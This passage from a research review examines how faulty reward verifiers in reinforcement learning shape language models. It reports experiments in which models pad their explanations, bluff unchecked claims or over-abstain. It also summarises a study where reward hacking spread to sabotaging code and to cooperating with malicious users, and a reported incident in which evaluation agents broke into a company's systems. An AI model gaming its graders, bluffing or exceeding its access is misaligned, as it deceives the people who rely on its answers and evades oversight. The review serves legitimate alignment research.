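| Noisy, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant extra reasons | 0.67, 0.64 |

The sufficiency verifier gives full reward if the cited features are enough to settle the decision, no matter how many others the explanation cites. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, in one case eight when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. A grader who checked only that a proof's cited theorems imply its conclusion would encourage the same padding.

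With the decision-only verifier, the model almost always stated the decision correctly, so the attempts in a group usually all got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated verifier often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO relies mostly on the ranking.

The noise results complicate the claim that random errors are harmless. Misreading each of ten features 15 percent of the time affects about 80 percent of explanations, so a low error rate per feature can still affect most responses with many parts. A proof with many separately graded steps would have the same problem.

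Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. When the same amount of misranking reached the model's updates, verifiers that were too generous did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict. On a second software setup the ratio was 3.2, but the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repeat runs, and clear damage in seven, but much less than in the original experiment. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. The direction of the effect is better established than its size.

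They recommend choosing the stricter verifier when in doubt. For mathematics, that favors rule-based answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. But if a model rarely solves a hard problem and the verifier rejects some of its few correct answers, more groups of attempts will earn no reward at all, and the model will learn nothing from them.

### What reduces the damage

Developers have several ways to limit these errors. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of many of them, including these:

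| Remedy | Measured effect | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a small model recheck answers that the rules reject | Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 2.8 points | The small model's own false acceptances are unknown |
| Train a judge on the tricks that fool it | Average false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42 | A fresh search found tricks that worked 9 to 31 percent of the time |
| Use a trusted verifier on some training steps | Every second step was enough to prevent collapse | The policy kept producing the trigger |
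| Adjust updates for the verifier's known error rates | Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers | It failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes |
| Reward the model's most common answer only if Lean can prove it | An average score of 35.4, against 35.6 with true answers | About 15 percent of the answers accepted were wrong |

The Lean result is good evidence for the optimists. Training went almost as well as with a perfect answer key. The errors probably arose in translating answers into Lean, where the policy may have had little control over them.

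Stopping early can also help if the developer can tell when to stop. The training reward is no guide, because it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need another judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Stopping there avoids the later decline but doesn't improve the policy beyond its peak.

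Another option is to update the verifier as the policy changes, which DeepSeek did with its proof grader. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh labels several times during training should raise the final gold score, but they didn't test this.

The evidence for these remedies is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Only seven tested a defense against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No study has shown that any remedy works against every kind of error.

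Audits address the problem most directly, but for advanced mathematics they would take a lot of expert time. If a model wrote as many attempted proofs as R1-Zero wrote answers, and the verifier accepted half, experts would have to read about 670,000 proofs to audit a quarter of the accepted ones. A developer could reduce that number by having a model translate some of the accepted proofs into Lean and asking experts to read only those where the translation fails or departs from the original argument.

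## What a model learns from a faulty reward

A developer can use an audit to measure how many accepted proofs are wrong, but not what the model learned from having them accepted. A model rewarded for bluffing may keep bluffing after training, when people rely on its answers and no program scores them. This can happen even if the verifier makes no mistakes, because checking final answers perfectly can still train a model to guess.

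### Guessing and abstaining

If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering and 0 by saying "I don't know". Answering therefore earns a higher average reward whenever p is above zero, even for a one-in-a-thousand guess on the AIME.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with students who bluff in exams. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that admits when it is unsure. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the competition problem sets MATH and Omni-MATH among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

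Kalai and colleagues also show that a model can pick up such errors in pretraining, before any reward. If 20 percent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in these cases, but a right-or-wrong reward discourages that.

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If the penalty is t/(1 − t), the average reward for answering is

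$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right:

| Chance of being right | Average reward without a penalty | Average reward with a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
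| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | −3.00 |

The penalty also changes the GRPO update. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, three are wrong and three abstain. Without a penalty, the wrong answers and the abstentions all get an advantage of −0.58, so the update makes abstaining less likely. With a penalty of 3, the mean reward is −0.875, and the advantages are +1.11 for a right answer, +0.52 for abstaining and −1.26 for a wrong answer, so the update makes abstaining more likely.

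In practice, a model may not learn to abstain on the right problems. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tried several penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70 percent of grade-school problems right when it answered. With a penalty of about 2.9, close to the one in the table, the trained model still answered 94 percent of new problems. Its accuracy had passed 75 percent within 40 training steps, which made answering worthwhile. It abstained on 11 percent of the problems it had found difficult before training and on only 1 percent of the others.

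With a penalty of about 9.4 for a wrong answer, answering yields a higher expected reward than abstaining only when accuracy is above 90 percent. Both models trained with this penalty learned to abstain on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. They would have received a higher reward by answering those problems.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

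A designer can avoid choosing a threshold by asking the model how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, while a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 60 percent confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20.

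Forecasters often use a logarithmic penalty, which also favors honest confidence, but it can make a model better off getting a problem wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that this can't happen with their squared penalty.

They tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.1 percent. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

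The gap also differed on tasks that the models hadn't trained on. It was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one. So training with a right-or-wrong reward on one kind of question made the model's confidence less reliable on others. This is a small effect in one model, but it shows that a fault in a reward can affect behavior outside the task.

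The remedy requires knowing whether the answer is right. For a proof that no program can check, the designer would have to compare the model's confidence with a grader's verdict. The model could then learn to predict whether the grader will accept the proof rather than whether it is valid.

### When a claim pays more than evidence

Bottman and Oblomkov's main experiments concern claims that receive reward without being checked. Suppose someone asks a model whether a short program is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, the answer is easy to test. If it answers "correct", passing some tests can't confirm this, because the tests may have missed a bug. Similarly, a computer can often check a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, but it has nothing to check if the model only claims that the conjecture is true.

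The reward pays b for "correct", whether or not the program has a bug. It pays r for "buggy" with a working counterexample and 0 for "buggy" without one. If the program does have a bug, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. The simplest prediction is therefore that the model will stay honest if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

and learn to bluff otherwise. A developer can measure p before training starts and set r and b accordingly.

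The researchers tested this on programs and on logic puzzles, in which a model has to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. If it doesn't, the model can prove this by listing everything that does follow. In one set of puzzles, the model's lists were valid 77 percent of the time, and it received a reward of 0.6 if it claimed that the statement followed but gave no valid proof. In the table, "honest answers" means the share of new puzzles on which the model correctly said that the statement didn't follow.

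| Reward for a valid list | Average reward for an honest attempt | pr/b | Honest answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.621 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.737 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 68–85% |
| 0.831 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 94–96% |
| 2.329 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 100% |

They tried seven combinations of model and task, including the abstention experiment, in which "I don't know" replaces the unchecked claim. They defined a collapse as a run that ended with honest answers at 20 percent or less, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

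The row at 0.95 doesn't fit the simple prediction, since bluffing earned a higher reward at the start. In all four runs, honest answers first fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered. The reward for valid lists had made the model better at writing them, raising its success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87. At that rate, honest attempts earned 0.64 on average, more than the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the attempts have to improve before the model stops making them.

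A lottery experiment tested this explanation by rewarding honest answers at random 77 percent of the time, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model got no extra reward for improving. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed to 1 percent or less, the opposite of what the model learned under the other reward.

The simple comparison also leaves out programs that really are correct. On those, training rightly makes the answer "correct" more likely, and this carries over to buggy programs. Taking this into account, a GRPO step makes the model more honest if

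$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward items on which the model still gives both answers, and κ measures the pull from items on which the unchecked claim is true. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles its answers to those items. With a ratio of 1.25, two code models initially identified about 65 percent of buggy programs as buggy. That share fell to 0 and 7 percent early in training, then rose to 39 and 49 percent by the end, so a developer who stopped at the low point would have concluded that the reward had failed.

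Rewarding a model too heavily for finding errors causes the opposite problem. With a ratio of 3, the same two models approved only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. A reward for refereeing proofs could likewise train a model to approve everything or to find fault with valid proofs.

The researchers suggest rewarding checked evidence generously at first, then reducing the reward once the success rate rises. On harder puzzles, they first trained a model with rewards only for answers it could prove. When they then lowered the ratio to 0.92, based on the original success rate, the model remained at least 67 percent honest. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest and ended at 47 percent or less.

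The bluffing models still carried information about whether a puzzle's statement followed from its facts, even though their answers no longer reflected it. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect this. In ten models that had collapsed, the probe still ranked a statement that followed above one that didn't 92 to 99 percent of the time. But its scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff it misclassified many puzzles, much as the models did in their answers.

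The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the thresholds come from only one or two runs. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, but the researchers only subtracted the mean. They calculate that dividing would move the threshold, so developers shouldn't assume it is always a ratio of 1.

### From cheating on one task to other misbehavior

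In those experiments, the bluffing did not spread far beyond the questions on which it had been rewarded. Anthropic reported a much wider spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). It taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

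Safety training on ordinary chat prompts improved the model's behavior in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but much less of the misbehavior spread to other situations. One explanation is that cheating strengthens a general tendency to behave badly only when it goes against the user's wishes.

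The researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks worked, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The experiment also involved programming rather than mathematics, so it does not establish that a model that learns to pad its proofs will sabotage code. Still, given this result, a developer who finds reward hacking in mathematics should test the model on other tasks too.

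A related pattern appeared outside training in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR inferred this motive from what the agents did and wrote. Its finding doesn't establish that a particular training reward caused their interest in the scorer.

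### Habits and goals

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume a model that learns to satisfy a faulty grader wants high scores, when it may only have learned a few bad habits. The training algorithm uses the reward to make some ways of acting more likely, but it doesn't give the model a desire for reward.

Turner imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Suppose the AI later works out that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. It still has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about getting reward.

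Turner disputes the objection that systems selected for earning a lot of reward should have reward as their goal. He replies that evolution selected for animals that passed on their genes, but people don't make this their overriding goal. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. He therefore rejects the reward hypothesis's view of reward as a statement of how good outcomes are.

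Turner's argument has an important exception. If a system is already thinking about how to get reward when it earns some, training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner also limits the essay to a family of algorithms that includes PPO, and says he hadn't analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument. Such a model has been trained on text about exams, graders and cheating, so it could plausibly think about its grader from the start of reward training.

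Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, distinguishes two ways training can fail. *Reward Function Design* explains that the reward itself may be wrong, as when an agent rewarded for writing a program that passes tests replaces the tests with code that always reports success. Or the reward may be right in training, but what the system learned from it leads to unwanted behavior in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it.

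A grader that accepts a proof with a gap gives the wrong reward. But even correct rewards might teach a model a habit that fails in a new situation. If a proof assistant rewards only valid proofs, and every theorem in training is true, the model might learn to look for a proof of whatever it is given. When a user asks about a false claim, it might then produce a convincing but invalid proof. A better proof checker wouldn't help, but adding false statements to the training set and rewarding the model for refuting them might.

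Byrnes's distinction doesn't apply exactly to current models. He describes systems with a separate component that learns to predict reward and uses those predictions to choose plans. GRPO has no such component, so any goals a language model has would have to be in the policy itself.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reward. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Yet reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would train it to lose as skillfully as it now wins. He also points out that, in practice, a penalty for lying punishes only the lies that are caught.

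Some readers disagreed about the importance of reward. One commented that people learn to drive quickly largely because they have earlier experience and other people designed roads and cars for them. If the same is true of mathematics, pretraining and the choice of problems might matter as much as the reward. Turner's argument partly supports this view, since the same reward can strengthen different habits depending on which ones a model starts with.

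### What each view predicts for mathematics

If Turner's argument is right, a model trained on mathematics will acquire the habits that earned reward. A model that often succeeded by finding useful lemmas will look for lemmas, and one that often succeeded by writing confident filler will write filler, even for readers who don't reward it. The model may not look for mistakes in a new grader unless thinking about graders was one of the habits that earned reward.

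In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes expects models trained with automatic checks to satisfy the literal terms of the check by any available means. He expects models trained with model judges to learn trickery, especially on hard problems that confuse the judge. A model trained with both may try to work out which kind of test it is taking and behave accordingly. He cautions that he relies on other people's reports about language models and that his claims concern behavior, not hidden motives.

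In mathematics, a model rewarded by answer checks would then neglect everything except the answer, while one rewarded by a grader would write proofs that look more rigorous than they are. The policy that learned to answer every problem with one harmless sentence fits the second prediction. But it fits Turner's account equally well, because a model can get into the habit of writing a sentence that earns reward without planning to deceive the judge.

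The abstention experiment is more useful for telling habits from reward-seeking. Models that abstained on problems they could reliably solve were giving up reward. A system good at maximizing reward would have answered the easy problems and abstained on the hard ones. The models' behavior looks more like a habit that spread from hard problems to easy ones. Anthropic's experiment also supports Turner's view that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, because telling the model that cheating was acceptable changed how it behaved elsewhere.

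METR's finding suggests the opposite. Agents that work hard to understand a scorer are at least thinking about how someone will judge them, and under Turner's exception, training could strengthen such thoughts. The agents were far more capable than the small models in the abstention experiment, so each result could be typical of its own kind of system.

Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Researchers could test for this in mathematics by telling a trained model that its grader rejects a certain valid method and accepts a flawed one, then giving it new problems that it could solve with the valid method. A model that had learned only mathematical habits would use the valid method and lose the reward, but one that reliably switched to the flawed method, across many graders and kinds of flaw, would be a reward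 optimizer by Turner's definition.
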